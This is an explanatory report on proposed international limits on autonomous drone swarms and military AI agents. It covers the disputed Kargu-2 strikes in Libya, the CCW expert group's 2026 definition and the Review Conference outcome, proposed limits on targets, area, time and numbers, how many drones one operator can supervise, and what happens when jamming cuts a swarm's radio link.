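# Limits on autonomous drone swarms and military AI agents, and whether they can be enforced

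## What are autonomous drone swarms and military AI agents?

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. A drone swarm is a group of drones that exchange information in flight and adjust to one another. An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to plan and carry out a series of actions towards a goal. A military agent might search video for targets, assign a drone to each and send the orders. Armed forces can combine the three, for instance by having an agent direct a swarm whose drones attack without human approval.

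Many governments, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) and some AI companies want to limit what such systems may do without human approval, where and for how long they may operate, and how many may operate at once. States have discussed such limits in Geneva for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty whose members decide by consensus, but they have not agreed on binding rules. They disagree partly about whether such weapons are acceptable at all and partly about enforcement. A state may refuse a limit, or accept it and cheat, and a rival that observed the limit would then face weapons it had denied itself.

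### Who chooses the target

An autonomous weapon is usually defined by what happens after a person switches it on. In a 2021 statement that Rešlová reproduces in *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a teaching case on the law of war, the ICRC described a weapon that attacks in response to its surroundings, using a "target profile", or general description of a type of target. The user does not choose the particular object or the exact time and place of the attack. Such a weapon does not need AI. Israel's Harpy, a cross between a missile and a small aircraft that dates from the 1980s, can linger over an area for up to nine hours and drops onto any air-defence radar it finds transmitting. The Turkish news outlet Anews notes that not every military drone is an autonomous weapon, since a remote operator may make all the decisions about targets and force.

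Soldiers and lawyers describe the human role by its place in the "loop" of finding, choosing and attacking a target. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each attack. With a human on the loop, the system attacks by itself while a person watches and can stop it. The United States counts this second kind of weapon as autonomous, even though a person supervises it.

News reports often conflate three different military uses of software. An army that wants to destroy trucks on a road could use any of them. In the first, a drone pilot sees a truck on a screen and marks it, and software then steers the drone over the last stretch, even if jamming cuts the radio link. This is called terminal guidance, and there is still a human in the loop because a person picked the truck. In the second, the crew sends out an autonomous weapon, a drone that carries a stored description of a military truck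 and attacks whatever matches it on the road. In the third, software sorts through satellite and drone images and gives an officer a list of likely trucks, and the officer decides which to hit and with what. The software only recommends targets, and the weapon may be an ordinary artillery shell.

The same equipment can fit more than one of these categories. Kallenborn (2025), in *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger*, explains that a drone with machine vision and a specialised AI chip may have a human in the loop, on the loop or out of the loop, depending on its code. Autonomy might be just one setting on a drone that crews otherwise fly by remote control.

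### The Kargu-2 in Libya

Attacks in Libya's civil war have become the standard example of how hard it is for outsiders to tell whether a weapon acted autonomously. In March 2020, forces of the UN-backed government in Tripoli, with Turkish military support, went on the offensive against the troops of Khalifa Haftar. A year later, a UN panel of experts reported that supply convoys and retreating fighters had been "hunted down and remotely engaged". The panel attributed these attacks to unmanned combat aircraft or to lethal autonomous weapons such as the Kargu-2, a small Turkish quadcopter that dives onto its target and explodes, without specifying which. It said the autonomous weapons' programming let them attack without a data link to an operator, which it called a true "fire, forget and find" capability.

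Some newspapers went further than the panel and took this to be the first time that robots had hunted people in war. The panel wrote "or", so its report doesn't specify which aircraft made which attack, and a drone that can attack without a link to its operator may still have had one at the time. The Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021) notes that the panel did not state for certain that such a weapon killed anybody. Heavy guns and rocket launchers supported the same offensive, which makes it even harder to trace any casualty to one drone.

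Ismail Demir, then head of Turkey's defence procurement agency, denied the story, saying that Turkish forces never engage a target they cannot identify with complete certainty and that a human controls the flight to the target. According to TurDef's *Demir Denies UN Report*, he also conceded that Turkey could field the autonomous capability if it chose. The chief executive of STM, the state-owned company that makes the Kargu, said that an operator presses a button and can cancel the attack at any time before the strike, EurAsian Times reported. Both men had an interest in denying the story. Demir was also describing Turkish military procedures, while the panel's paragraph is about an offensive by Libyan government forces.

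UNIDIR, the United Nations' disarmament research institute, concluded in *Libya's UAV Strike Should Galvanize Efforts to Do Something About Autonomous Weapons* that it was impossible to say whether the strike had been autonomous. If the drones carried out every step of the attack themselves and could distinguish many kinds of target, most definitions of autonomous weapons would cover them. If they only locked onto an object in the camera's view and followed it, they were closer to a heat-seeking missile. The quadcopter would have looked the same to an observer on the ground in either case. UNIDIR thought the truth was probably somewhere between these two, and doubted that even taking a drone apart would always settle the question.

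### Disputes over the definition

Even full knowledge of the Libyan strike would not have settled the argument, because governments and scholars define autonomous weapons differently. *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Lundgren and Wood, 2026) sorts the competing definitions into broad and demanding ones. Under the broad definitions, which the US Department of Defense and the ICRC both use, a weapon need only be able to select and engage targets without further human input. They therefore cover land mines and missile interceptors that armies have owned for decades. Read literally, they could even cover a chatbot that picks out foreign users online and posts propaganda to them.

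Demanding definitions have the opposite fault. British doctrine once reserved the word "autonomous" for systems able to understand "higher-level intent and direction", which allowed the government to declare that it had no such weapons and planned none. In 2022 the philosophers Mariarosaria Taddeo and Alexander Blanchard proposed that an autonomous weapon must at least be able to change its own internal states in pursuit of a goal, and may also change the rules by which it does so. Lundgren and Wood object that this definition settles the debate over a ban in advance, because no test could establish beforehand how such a weapon would behave, so nobody could lawfully deploy it. They prefer a short base definition to which users add terms for their purpose. This approach is sensible for scholars and engineers. Treaty drafters could use it too, but they would still have to agree on one version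 and persuade rival armies to accept it.

The CCW's expert group has a working definition. Its chair told a later United Nations meeting that the group had adopted its report by consensus on 4 September 2026. According to Lundgren and Wood, the report describes a lethal autonomous weapon as a system that can find, choose and attack a target, and cause loss of life in doing so, without its human operator taking part in those steps. The opening sentence of an earlier draft, the CCW GGE on LAWS's *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2025), had not mentioned loss of life. South Korea pressed for wording of this kind, while Panama objected that the law of war also protects civilians from injury and their property from attack.

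Before the text was adopted, the chair said the group understood it to mean that a system is judged by what it can do, regardless of what its designers built it for, according to a United Nations transcript. Lundgren and Wood find this far too broad, since debris from an interceptor that only shoots at missiles can kill people below.

The text also has an exception for attacks on a "specific group of targets". The chair explained that this means a group determined by the people planning or carrying out the attack, such as a particular formation they have identified. A category within which the system chooses what to hit does not qualify. Ireland called the exception a loophole, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), because the operator's knowledge of the targets goes out of date the longer and farther the weapon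 travels. The exception also complicates enforcement, because an inspector who later examined a drone would need to know what its crew knew. On the chair's reading, the same drone might fall outside the definition when its crew has located a certain tank platoon and inside it when the crew has told it to look for tanks.

### Swarms and agents

Drones in a swarm coordinate with one another. One may find a target and pass it to another, or the group may close the gap when it loses a member. A large attack is not necessarily a swarm. Russia launched about 5,300 Shahed-type attack drones at Ukrainian cities in October 2025 alone, according to *Defining Autonomy*, a report from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington. Drones that each follow a programmed route to fixed coordinates do not respond to one another, but from the ground they can look like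 a swarm. Kallenborn suggests watching whether the drones change their behaviour in response to events, since a preset route does not adapt and a person is unlikely to be steering each of several hundred drones.

The Kargu has since become a swarm weapon. TurDef reported in *Single-drone era ends as STM tests live swarm strike* that, in a Turkish live-fire trial, 20 of them flew to the target area under one operator's supervision, split into three groups and struck several targets at once. STM staged another such attack, with anti-personnel warheads, at a Turkish military exercise in 2026. The company advertises that its swarming drones detect, share and rank targets and carry out coordinated attacks "autonomously". Elsewhere it describes the Kargu as working entirely under operator control, with a "Man-in-the-Loop" for detecting and engaging targets. Both descriptions could be true if a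 person approves the attack and the swarm only divides up the work. That person's control over the targets would then depend heavily on whether they approved 20 particular targets or an area.

An AI agent can operate from outside a weapon. CSIS argues that the decision to strike is moving from the drone to command software, which combines sensor data, assigns targets to drones and will in time choose when to attack. CSIS wants the US definition of an autonomous weapon to include any agent that can select and engage targets, whether it runs in a munition or in a command post. The proposal is largely sensible, because a rule about drones alone would not cover an army whose drones only follow orders from a program. But covering command software would make inspection harder, because it leaves no wreckage on a battlefield.

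### What armed forces have by late 2026

Ukraine fields around 400 types of drone and uses hundreds of thousands of drones a month, and CSIS puts drones' share of strike missions at roughly 80 per cent on both sides of the war. Most of this work is still manual, and a single small attack drone can take three to six people to fly, supply with information and command. Ukraine's Delta software shows units a common map and keeps track of their drones, and automatic target recognition is routine. Officially, Ukraine has no weapons that select and attack targets without a human. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) relays a claim by Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone developer, that Ukraine tested such weapons in about mid-2024. By his account, ten drones near the town of Chasiv Yar cut their radio links, searched for Russian soldiers and killed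 them. The Ukrainian government has not confirmed the claim, and a drone developer has a commercial motive to make it.

Russia is building a counterpart to Delta, called Svod, and keeps revising its V2U attack drone. CSIS is inconsistent about how autonomous Russia's drones are. It describes the V2U as fully autonomous and says Russia already fields such systems, but it also says no country has yet fielded a drone that does everything from navigation to attack by itself.

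China has shown its swarms mostly in tests. The state-owned China Electronics Technology Group flew 119 small fixed-wing drones together in 2017, and in 2020 it demonstrated drones that soldiers could launch in volleys from tubes on a truck. Chinese authorities have published little about what a human must approve before such a swarm attacks. Israel has had the Harpy for decades, and its army also uses software known as the Gospel, which recommends targets to human analysts.

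The United States is spending heavily on military autonomy, under a policy that calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. The Pentagon set up a Defense Autonomous Warfare Group in late 2025 with $225 million and requested roughly $54 billion for the group for fiscal year 2027. Its Maven Smart System, which supports intelligence and targeting, became a formal programme in March 2026. Early that year, the Pentagon also opened a $100 million prize contest for "orchestrator" software that would let one operator command a mixed fleet of drones in plain language. Currently, CSIS found, each manufacturer supplies control software that works only for its own drones.

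On 30 September 2026, the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to speed the adoption of autonomous and robotic systems across the armed forces. The command still needs legislation from Congress, and the target date for establishing it is 1 October 2027 (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). An interim team called Project Agincourt is preparing for its launch. Each service will also set up its own component command (Myers and Tucker, 2026, *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command*).

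### What enforcing a limit involves

Enforcing a limit on these weapons involves three tasks: agreeing on the limit, detecting breaches and responding to them.

Any agreement needs a text that the states with these weapons will accept, and in Geneva a single objection can block it. A vague definition is easier to accept, but it also gives a state accused of breaking the rule more room to argue that the rule never covered its weapon.

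Autonomous weapons are harder to detect than nuclear weapons, where inspectors can look for the centrifuges that enrich uranium. Building a simple autonomous weapon takes only basic programming skill, and Kallenborn mentions hobbyists who have built sentry guns that aim and fire paintballs by themselves. Kallenborn would therefore focus less on watching factories and more on examining how armies use drones in combat and the wreckage the drones leave behind.

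Other states could respond to a breach with economic or diplomatic sanctions, but they must be willing to impose them on the evidence they have. Libya shows that detecting a breach is not enough. There was no agreed rule on autonomous weapons that the Kargu-2 could have broken, but the Security Council had imposed an arms embargo on the country, and UNIDIR had no doubt that the drones violated it. That breach was far easier to establish than who chose the targets, yet the embargo did not keep the drones out.

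## Which limits have been proposed, and what have governments agreed?

Governments and humanitarian organisations have proposed limits on what an autonomous weapon may hit, where and for how long it may search, how many attacks it may make, and when a person must approve an attack or be able to stop it. Governments have agreed on much less. In September 2026 the CCW's expert group adopted a non-binding text, and in November the Convention's members gave the group two more years to draw up an instrument, without deciding whether it will be legally binding.

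A hypothetical attack shows how the limits differ. An army learns that an enemy tank battalion has moved into a valley with three villages, and launches 200 drones. Each carries one explosive charge and can fly for two hours. The drones share what they see so that no two attack the same target, and their software holds descriptions of tanks, artillery, lorries, buses and armed people. An officer approves the launch, and the drones make all later decisions themselves.

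The law of war already applies to this attack. As Anews summarises it, the army must distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take feasible precautions to protect them. Those rules do not settle how much of these judgments the officer may hand over to software.

### Limits on targets

The strictest proposal on targets is in the ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026). It would ban any autonomous weapon that is triggered by a person's presence or whose target profile describes people. The army in the valley would have to delete the description of armed people from its drones' target profile. The drones could presumably still strike a tank with a crew inside, because the profile describes the tank. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine a realistic battle in which weapons that target people would pose no risk of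 killing civilians, or soldiers who are wounded or trying to surrender. It also warns that police might adopt such weapons and criminals might obtain them.

The ICRC would also restrict autonomous weapons to "military objectives by nature", such as tanks, missiles, military radars and warships, which are military whatever they are doing. A civilian bus becomes a lawful target while it carries troops, but it may have gone back to carrying villagers by the time a drone finds it. Under this rule, the 200 drones could hunt tanks and artillery but not buses or borrowed lorries. An enemy that knew of the rule could move ammunition in civilian lorries, and the army would then need people to pick those targets. The expert group still had the restriction in its December 2025 draft but left it out of the July 2026 draft.

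### Limits on area, time and numbers

The expert group agreed in a 2023 report that states should limit the types of target, duration and scope of these weapons' operations, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. The 2026 draft went further. Its restrictions cover scale, type of target, time, space and number of engagements, according to Bonnie Docherty's statement to the group, Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026). These limits have no figures attached, so each army would choose its own.

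In the valley, an area limit might confine the drones to a wooded slope away from the villages, and a time limit might cut the search from two hours to 20 minutes. The time limit also reduces how far a drone can stray from that area if its navigation fails. At 100 kilometres an hour, it could fly 200 kilometres in two hours but only about 33 in 20 minutes. A shorter search also gives civilians less time to enter the area after launch and make the officer's information out of date.

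Limits on numbers are easier to get round. If an army may have only 50 drones in the air at once, it can still make 200 attacks by sending four waves of 50. A limit of 50 attacks per operation would stop it after the first wave, unless somebody authorised a new operation. Capping the total number of drones used would work only if each drone exploded on impact, because 50 reusable drones with four bombs each could also make 200 attacks. A useful cap would therefore have to limit attacks over a specified period. Some proposals would also cap the number of AI agents running at once, which would restrict the command software instead of the drones.

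### Approval, abort and automatic shut-off

The strictest control is to require a person to approve each attack, in which case the drones would no longer be operating as autonomous weapons. Each of the 200 drones would send back a picture of its target and wait for an answer, so the army would need working radio links and enough operators.

A looser rule would let a person approve a group of targets in advance. The U.S. delegation's *Agenda item 5(b)* (2020), a statement on autonomous weapons, explains that the US military already classes a missile that can recognise tanks as semi-autonomous when an operator has picked out the tank. The exception for a "specific group of targets" in the September 2026 definition extends this reasoning to groups. The 200 drones might therefore fall outside the definition if the officer sent them against the tank battalion already located, even though they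 would divide the tanks among themselves.

According to Docherty, the draft also required that only a human could change the weapon's targets or mission, and that forces be able to deactivate or neutralise it. If the 200 drones found no tanks, their software could not add farm lorries to their target list. If refugees entered the valley, the officer could call off the attack, provided the drones could still receive the order.

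Drones that cannot receive an order to stop would need an automatic shut-off, which would make them land or disarm themselves after a set time or when their radio link failed. Docherty did not list such a device among the draft's requirements, but the CCW's 1996 amended protocol on mines offers a precedent. At least 90 per cent of the anti-personnel mines that an army scatters from aircraft or artillery must destroy themselves within 30 days, and a back-up must make almost all the others inert within 120 days. For drones, the period would be minutes or hours. Shut-off on loss of the link would put the attacker at a greater disadvantage than shut-off after a set time, because an enemy could end the attack by jamming.

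### Keeping AI from launching nuclear weapons

A ban on AI launching nuclear weapons could restrict the enemy's response to the 200 drones, though it would not cover the drones themselves, which carry ordinary explosives. If the drones flew towards a base that housed nuclear bombers, the enemy's warning software might classify them as the start of a larger attack. The ban would prevent that software from launching nuclear weapons without a human decision.

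On 1 December 2025 the General Assembly voted 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions, to demand human control and oversight of nuclear command systems, including those that use AI, until states eliminate nuclear weapons. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* lists the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea among the nine opponents. The United States, Britain and France voted against the resolution even though they had declared in 2022 that they would keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. President Joe Biden and China's president, Xi Jinping, affirmed the same principle in November 2024.

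### Prohibit some weapons, regulate the rest

Most supporters of a treaty want to prohibit some autonomous weapons outright and regulate the others. According to Excélsior's *Los países enfrentan el desafío de regular los "robots asesinos"*, the ICRC wants to prohibit weapons that target people and weapons whose effects the user cannot adequately foresee or control. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of more than 300 organisations, also wants to ban weapons that target people or that humans cannot meaningfully control.

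The ICRC's approach would forbid using the 200 drones, however small the area, if they kept learning in flight and changed what they treated as a tank, because the officer could not then know in advance what they would attack. If their behaviour were predictable and they attacked only tanks, the army could use them within limits on area, time and numbers.

The distinction between the two groups would be less clear in practice, because a list of targets is software. An army could load a description of people into a tank-hunting drone shortly before launch.

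### Voluntary commitments

Outside the Geneva talks, the United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in February 2023. More than 50 states have since endorsed it, though not Russia or China. These states promise to test their systems, train the people who use them, review new weapons for legality and be able to switch off any system that behaves in unintended ways. An army that followed the declaration could still launch 200 drones at any lawful target. The declaration is not binding and does not provide for inspections.

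The declaration developed alongside the REAIM summits on responsible military AI, which the Netherlands and South Korea started in The Hague in 2023. About 60 states endorsed a non-binding "Blueprint for Action" at the second summit, in Seoul in 2024, but China did not. At the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only about a third of the states present signed the closing declaration, and neither the United States nor China did.

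### The expert group's text of September 2026

The text that the CCW's expert group adopted on 4 September has broader support than these declarations, because any party to the Convention, including Russia, China and the United States, could have blocked it. The group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, presented the text the following week at a preparatory meeting, transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. He said that, besides the definition, it affirms that the law of war applies to lethal autonomous weapons and requires control and human judgment to ensure that their use complies with the law. He said it also covers ways to reduce risk over a weapon's life and responsibility for what the weapon does.

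The definition covers "one or more" weapons working together (InfoCom, *ΟΗΕ*, 2026), so the 200 drones and their shared software could count as a single system.

The group reached consensus by cutting disputed text. According to a United Nations transcript, the chair told delegates on 3 September that he had removed a paragraph because they could not agree on its verb. Some objected to "shall" as treaty language, while "should" risked weakening duties that states already had. Austria regretted the deletion and said the paragraph had dealt with manufacturing, among other things.

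The group cut more from the text before adopting it. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that the final version does not mention the design and development of weapons, ethical considerations, or predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. Human Rights Watch blames Russia and the United States, among others, for insisting on changes to provisions that had wide support. Norway regretted that the group had dropped a requirement for humans to authorise significant changes to a weapon's mission and targets. The ICRC regretted the loss of the ban on unpredictable weapons.

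Delegations disagreed about how much practical guidance remained in the report. Brazil thought it contained a baseline of measures for putting human judgment into practice. The ICRC thought it mostly restated general principles and lacked the specific operational guidance that weapon developers and armed forces need.

Before the text was adopted, Türkiye's delegate said for the record that, in Türkiye's reading, the references to control and human judgment set no new legal standard and did not require constant direct human control at every phase of a weapon's use. Türkiye also understood that the text did not require states to share source code or training data.

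On that reading, the officer who launched the 200 drones could claim to have exercised control by choosing the valley, the target list and the launch time. Another government might call that too little, but these principles contain no figure it could cite. The loss of traceability also matters for enforcement, because a record of how a weapon chose its target is one of the few things that could later show whether a person was involved.

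### What the main military powers want

Russia argued most plainly against new rules at the preparatory meeting. Its delegate said that existing law fully covers weapons that use AI and that Russia saw no convincing argument for further prohibitions or restrictions. Russia also argued that autonomous weapons have big advantages and could do less harm. It called human control important but wanted each state to choose its form, which would leave armies to judge whether their own attacks were under enough human control.

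Russia wants the talks to stay within the CCW, where it has a veto. It voted against a General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons in 2023, arguing that the text would undermine the Convention's expert group, according to the United Nations' *First Committee Approves New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*. The Russian Foreign Ministry's *Statement by the Representative of the Delegation of the Russian Federation* (2024) called the aim of that year's resolution unacceptable.

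The United States welcomed the new definition and the paragraphs on human judgment. It wanted a multi-year mandate, with more meetings, so that experts could work out how existing law applies and when a modified weapon needs a new legal review. It also suggested that states voluntarily tell one another how they meet their obligations. In early October it proposed a five-year process towards a non-binding instrument, Excélsior reported.

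The United States had been blunter in 2025, when it voted against a separate resolution on military AI that it had supported the year before. Reaching Critical Will's *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6* quotes the US warning against "a global governance regime designed to institute centralised control over a critical technology" and over American soldiers. That objection applies to almost any international limit, even a loosely drafted one.

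China said little at the preparatory meeting beyond supporting the continuous development of rules and asking for a mandate that everyone could accept. Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde of the French Institute of International Relations told Excélsior that China is deliberately ambiguous, declaring itself in favour of a binding instrument once conditions are ripe. China's 2022 working paper described unacceptable weapons by five features, one of which was that nobody could stop them once they had started. A ban on those terms would probably not cover the 200 drones if the officer had a working abort button.

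India stressed that states face different security conditions and that rules should not impede legitimate research or stigmatise new technology. It wanted the expert group to keep deliberating and to compare how countries apply the existing principles at home, and it opposed a parallel set of rules elsewhere. Israel also called the CCW the most appropriate forum. It emphasised that the September text left the nature of any instrument open, and it did not argue in detail against a treaty.

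Ukraine depends on drones to hold off a larger army, so it has more reason than most states to weigh the military drawbacks of a treaty. It was still among the states that supported a protocol or would have accepted one, according to LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026). The article relays a Guardian report and does not quote the Ukrainian government.

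### The case for a treaty

Supporters of a treaty argued that the expert group had done its work and that another round of discussion would only repeat it. Austria feared that, without common rules, each country would interpret the law in its own way, weakening it. New Zealand wanted shared obligations to strengthen compliance with the law of war. During the group's last session, Brazil had called for negotiations on behalf of 47 states, and Algeria on behalf of the CCW's African members. Human Rights Watch counted 76 supporters by early September, including 70 of the CCW's 128 parties, a majority.

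Singapore shared the hope for binding rules but warned against adopting them too early. Its delegate said a treaty would hardly be effective if the states with significant capabilities in these weapons stayed out. The ICRC, which supports a treaty, addressed the timing concern by arguing that negotiators could settle the open questions once talks had begun. Singapore's concern about membership is harder to address, because negotiations alone cannot make an unwilling military power join.

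Few governments openly oppose negotiations. On 29 October 2026, 163 states in the First Committee, the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee, backed a resolution calling for them. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN chief urges ‘action’ to rein in ‘merciless’ autonomous weapons* (2026) reported that the United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus voted against it. Nine states abstained, including China, Iran and Saudi Arabia.

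The committee has voted on the subject every year since 2023. Votes in favour fell from 164 that year to 161 in 2024, according to Stop Killer Robots' *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* (2024), and to 156 in 2025, according to its *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025). Over the same period, the resolutions became more demanding. In 2023 the committee asked the UN secretary-general for a report, and in 2025 it urged the CCW to finish its elements with a view to future negotiations.

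The opposition has also changed. India voted against the 2023 resolution, along with Russia, Belarus, Mali and Niger, but the United States did not. These votes do not oblige any state to negotiate. The five states that opposed the 2026 text include three of the most important builders or users of military drones.

### The November 2026 conference

The CCW's members met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November for their Seventh Review Conference. Beforehand, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed opening negotiations on rules to prevent or limit killing by machines without human control or accountability, according to Texas Public Radio's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch and Stop Killer Robots asked for a protocol within a year (Human Rights Watch, 2026).

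Stop Killer Robots counted more than 95 countries that expressed support for a treaty during the conference, but that was not enough under the consensus rule. Khaama Press, citing Reuters, reported that the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the supporters' approach.

Russia had also started a procedural dispute before the conference to keep the European Union from denouncing the war in Ukraine there. Procedural disagreements then prevented members from reviewing how well states observe the Convention's existing protocols, which suggests that the same forum would struggle to supervise a new one.

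The members reached a compromise in the early hours of 21 November. The conference's president, Julien Thöni, told reporters that some delegations would not accept the word "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. In 2027 and 2028, the expert group will instead "elaborate" an instrument on how the law of war applies to autonomous weapons. In 2028 it is to recommend the instrument's legal form, which could be a binding protocol.

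Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said that a binding instrument was still possible, Anews reported. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity. The wording supports both views. The group has a mandate to produce an instrument for the first time, as its previous mandate covered only the elements of one. But the states that rejected the word "negotiate" can also reject a binding protocol in 2028, and even if they allow one, it would bind only the states that chose to accept it.

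Supporters could also negotiate a treaty outside the CCW. Before the conference, Stop Killer Robots named the General Assembly as a possible forum if consensus failed. No single state could block a vote there, but states that opposed the treaty could still refuse to join.

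## Can people supervise a large swarm, and what happens when its radio link is jammed?

Several of the limits proposed in Geneva depend on a person who approves attacks or can call them off. That person needs a working link to the drones and enough time to look at each target. A large swarm can find targets faster than anyone can look at them, and an enemy can jam the link.

### How many drones one person can handle

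Researchers who study how people work with robots use the term "fan-out" for the number of robots that one person can supervise to a given standard. A simple formula estimates it from how long a robot can run without attention and how long the operator needs to deal with it:

robots per operator = (time alone ÷ attention time) + 1

Suppose a scouting drone can fly by itself for 90 seconds and then needs 10 seconds of its operator's attention. While it flies alone, the operator has time for nine other drones, so one person can handle ten (90 ÷ 10 + 1). If each drone needs 30 seconds of attention, the number drops to four.

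In *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026) consider it impractical to set one figure for all swarms, because the result varies so much with the task, the controls and the swarm's behaviour. The formula also works best when drones need attention at regular intervals, which they rarely do in an attack. The 200 drones sent against a tank battalion in a valley might need almost no attention for half an hour and then find the whole battalion at once.

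If a person had to approve each of those attacks and each decision took 10 seconds, one operator would need more than 33 minutes to make all 200 decisions. By then, a tank column driving at 30 kilometres an hour would have moved about 17 kilometres. One operator can make six decisions a minute, so the army would need 34 operators, working without a pause, to make all 200 within a minute.

Ten seconds is also little time to tell a tank from a tractor, look for villagers nearby and judge how many of them the explosion might kill. At 30 seconds per decision, the army would need 100 operators. It could need fewer if one approval covered ten vehicles in the same picture. Ten operators could then give the 20 approvals in a minute, but only if they checked ten vehicles as quickly as one, and they might miss a bus among the tanks.

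### One commander and 100 robots

The best evidence that one person can direct a large swarm comes from OFFSET, a programme run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023), in *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, measured the workload of two "swarm commanders" at Fort Campbell, a US Army base, in November 2021. The two mostly took turns commanding small drones and ground vehicles that searched a mock town for a high-value target. On the main measurement days, they had 81 to 93 real robots and 30 to 125 simulated ones.

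The commander wore a virtual-reality headset that showed a model of the town, while sensors recorded heart rate, breathing, posture and voice. Software used these readings to estimate the commander's workload every few seconds, and classed only 3.2 per cent of 12,181 estimates as overload. In *How many robots can a single human supervise?*, an Oregon State University interview, Julie Adams said that the peaks lasted three to five minutes, for instance when high winds disrupted the drones. The commanders told Adams that they had never felt unable to continue.

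They managed this because a commander picked a ready-made "play", such as surveying a building, instead of steering individual robots. Software could then choose robots with suitable cameras and send them there, and drones with low batteries automatically requested replacements. By the fan-out formula, a person who gives each robot 10 seconds of attention can supervise 100 of them only if each can run alone for 990 seconds, or 16.5 minutes. The drones' batteries lasted 10 to 20 minutes, so at that rate a person would have checked each drone about once per flight.

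A second OFFSET team built its system so that one operator could command more than 150 vehicles, according to *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023). *Towards Bi-Directional Communication in Human-Swarm Teaming* (2018), a survey of earlier research, found that an operator's workload can stay constant as a swarm grows if the operator directs the group instead of individual members. The operator then makes fewer decisions about each drone, which is a drawback if the law expects a human judgment about each target.

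OFFSET did not test that kind of judgment, because the "fighters", "civilians" and "bombs" in the town were printed tags, similar to QR codes, which the robots' cameras could read easily. The commander never had to decide whether a blurred figure was holding a rifle. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that a system that had to recognise real objects might make more mistakes and increase the commander's workload. The team had tried live video in earlier exercises and found it little use outdoors, because the pictures were poor, bandwidth was limited and robots often lost contact.

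Both commanders had also helped build the system, and other people changed the batteries and watched for accidents. The workload figures are partly estimates because the headset left no room for an eye tracker and the noise meter kept failing. The study is good evidence that one well-trained person can send 100 robots around a town, but it provides little evidence about whether that person could judge 100 targets.

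Swarms also change size during a battle, as the enemy shoots drones down or reinforcements arrive. Hunt and colleagues had 34 people watch seven-second clips of between 4 and 24 simulated drones and name the colour of the one that vanished. Adding or removing two or four drones between clips barely affected accuracy, but it fell when the number jumped by eight or more. After small reductions, people tended to report a higher workload than when the number had stayed the same. The participants were volunteers recruited online, and software could do most of this monitoring for a real operator. Even so, the results suggest that an operator who takes over a colleague's drones in mid-attack will make more mistakes.

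In early 2026 the Pentagon published video of a test with live warheads, in which one soldier directed three small attack drones against separate targets at the same time. According to the Polish technology site Chip.pl, the soldier gave general orders instead of flying the drones, and Auterion software on each drone organised the attacks by set priorities. Lorenz Meier, chief executive of Auterion, which sells the software, called this a historic level of trust in drones that the operator does not directly control. One person could approve three targets in half a minute, so the test is less relevant to supervising a large swarm than to losing communications. Chip.pl reported that each drone keeps trying to complete its task even if it loses all contact with the operator.

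### What a drone does when the link fails

A jammer transmits noise on the frequencies that a drone and its operator use, until the receiver can no longer pick out the signal. The defender usually has an advantage because its jammer is closer to the drone than the operator is, and in open air a radio signal weakens with the square of the distance. If the operator is ten kilometres from the drone and a jammer of equal power is one kilometre away, the noise reaches the drone 100 times as strong as the operator's signal. The operator can hop between frequencies, use a directional antenna or relay the signal through another drone, and the defender can respond with more power or more jammers. Hills and buildings can also cut links even without jamming, as the OFFSET teams found.

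Approving an attack requires a two-way link, because the drone must send a picture and the operator must send an answer. A jammer near the operator may block only the picture, in which case the operator could still order the drones to stop but couldn't see what they were doing. If the jammer is near the drones instead, it may block only the orders, and the operator could watch an attack on the wrong vehicle without being able to prevent it.

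Drones in a swarm may still be able to communicate with each other after losing contact with their operator. For example, two drones 100 metres apart are much closer to each other than to a jammer a kilometre away. The 200 drones in the valley could therefore keep dividing up targets among themselves while the officer who launched them saw only a blank screen.

The army has to decide before launch what its drones will do if their radio link is jammed. They can turn back, which protects the villages but lets the enemy stop the whole attack with a few jammers. Drones that rely on satellite navigation may not find their way back, because the enemy can jam those signals too. The drones can also circle or land until the link returns. But circling uses up the battery and makes them easier to shoot down, and the enemy may capture a drone on the ground.

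The remaining option is to carry on, and whether a person still controls the attack depends on what the operator approved before the link failed. If the operator had marked a particular tank, terminal guidance can take the drone to it, and a person has still chosen the target. If the drone goes on to look for another tank by itself, it has become an autonomous weapon. An enemy jammer could therefore remove the human from the loop after the swarm has left its base.

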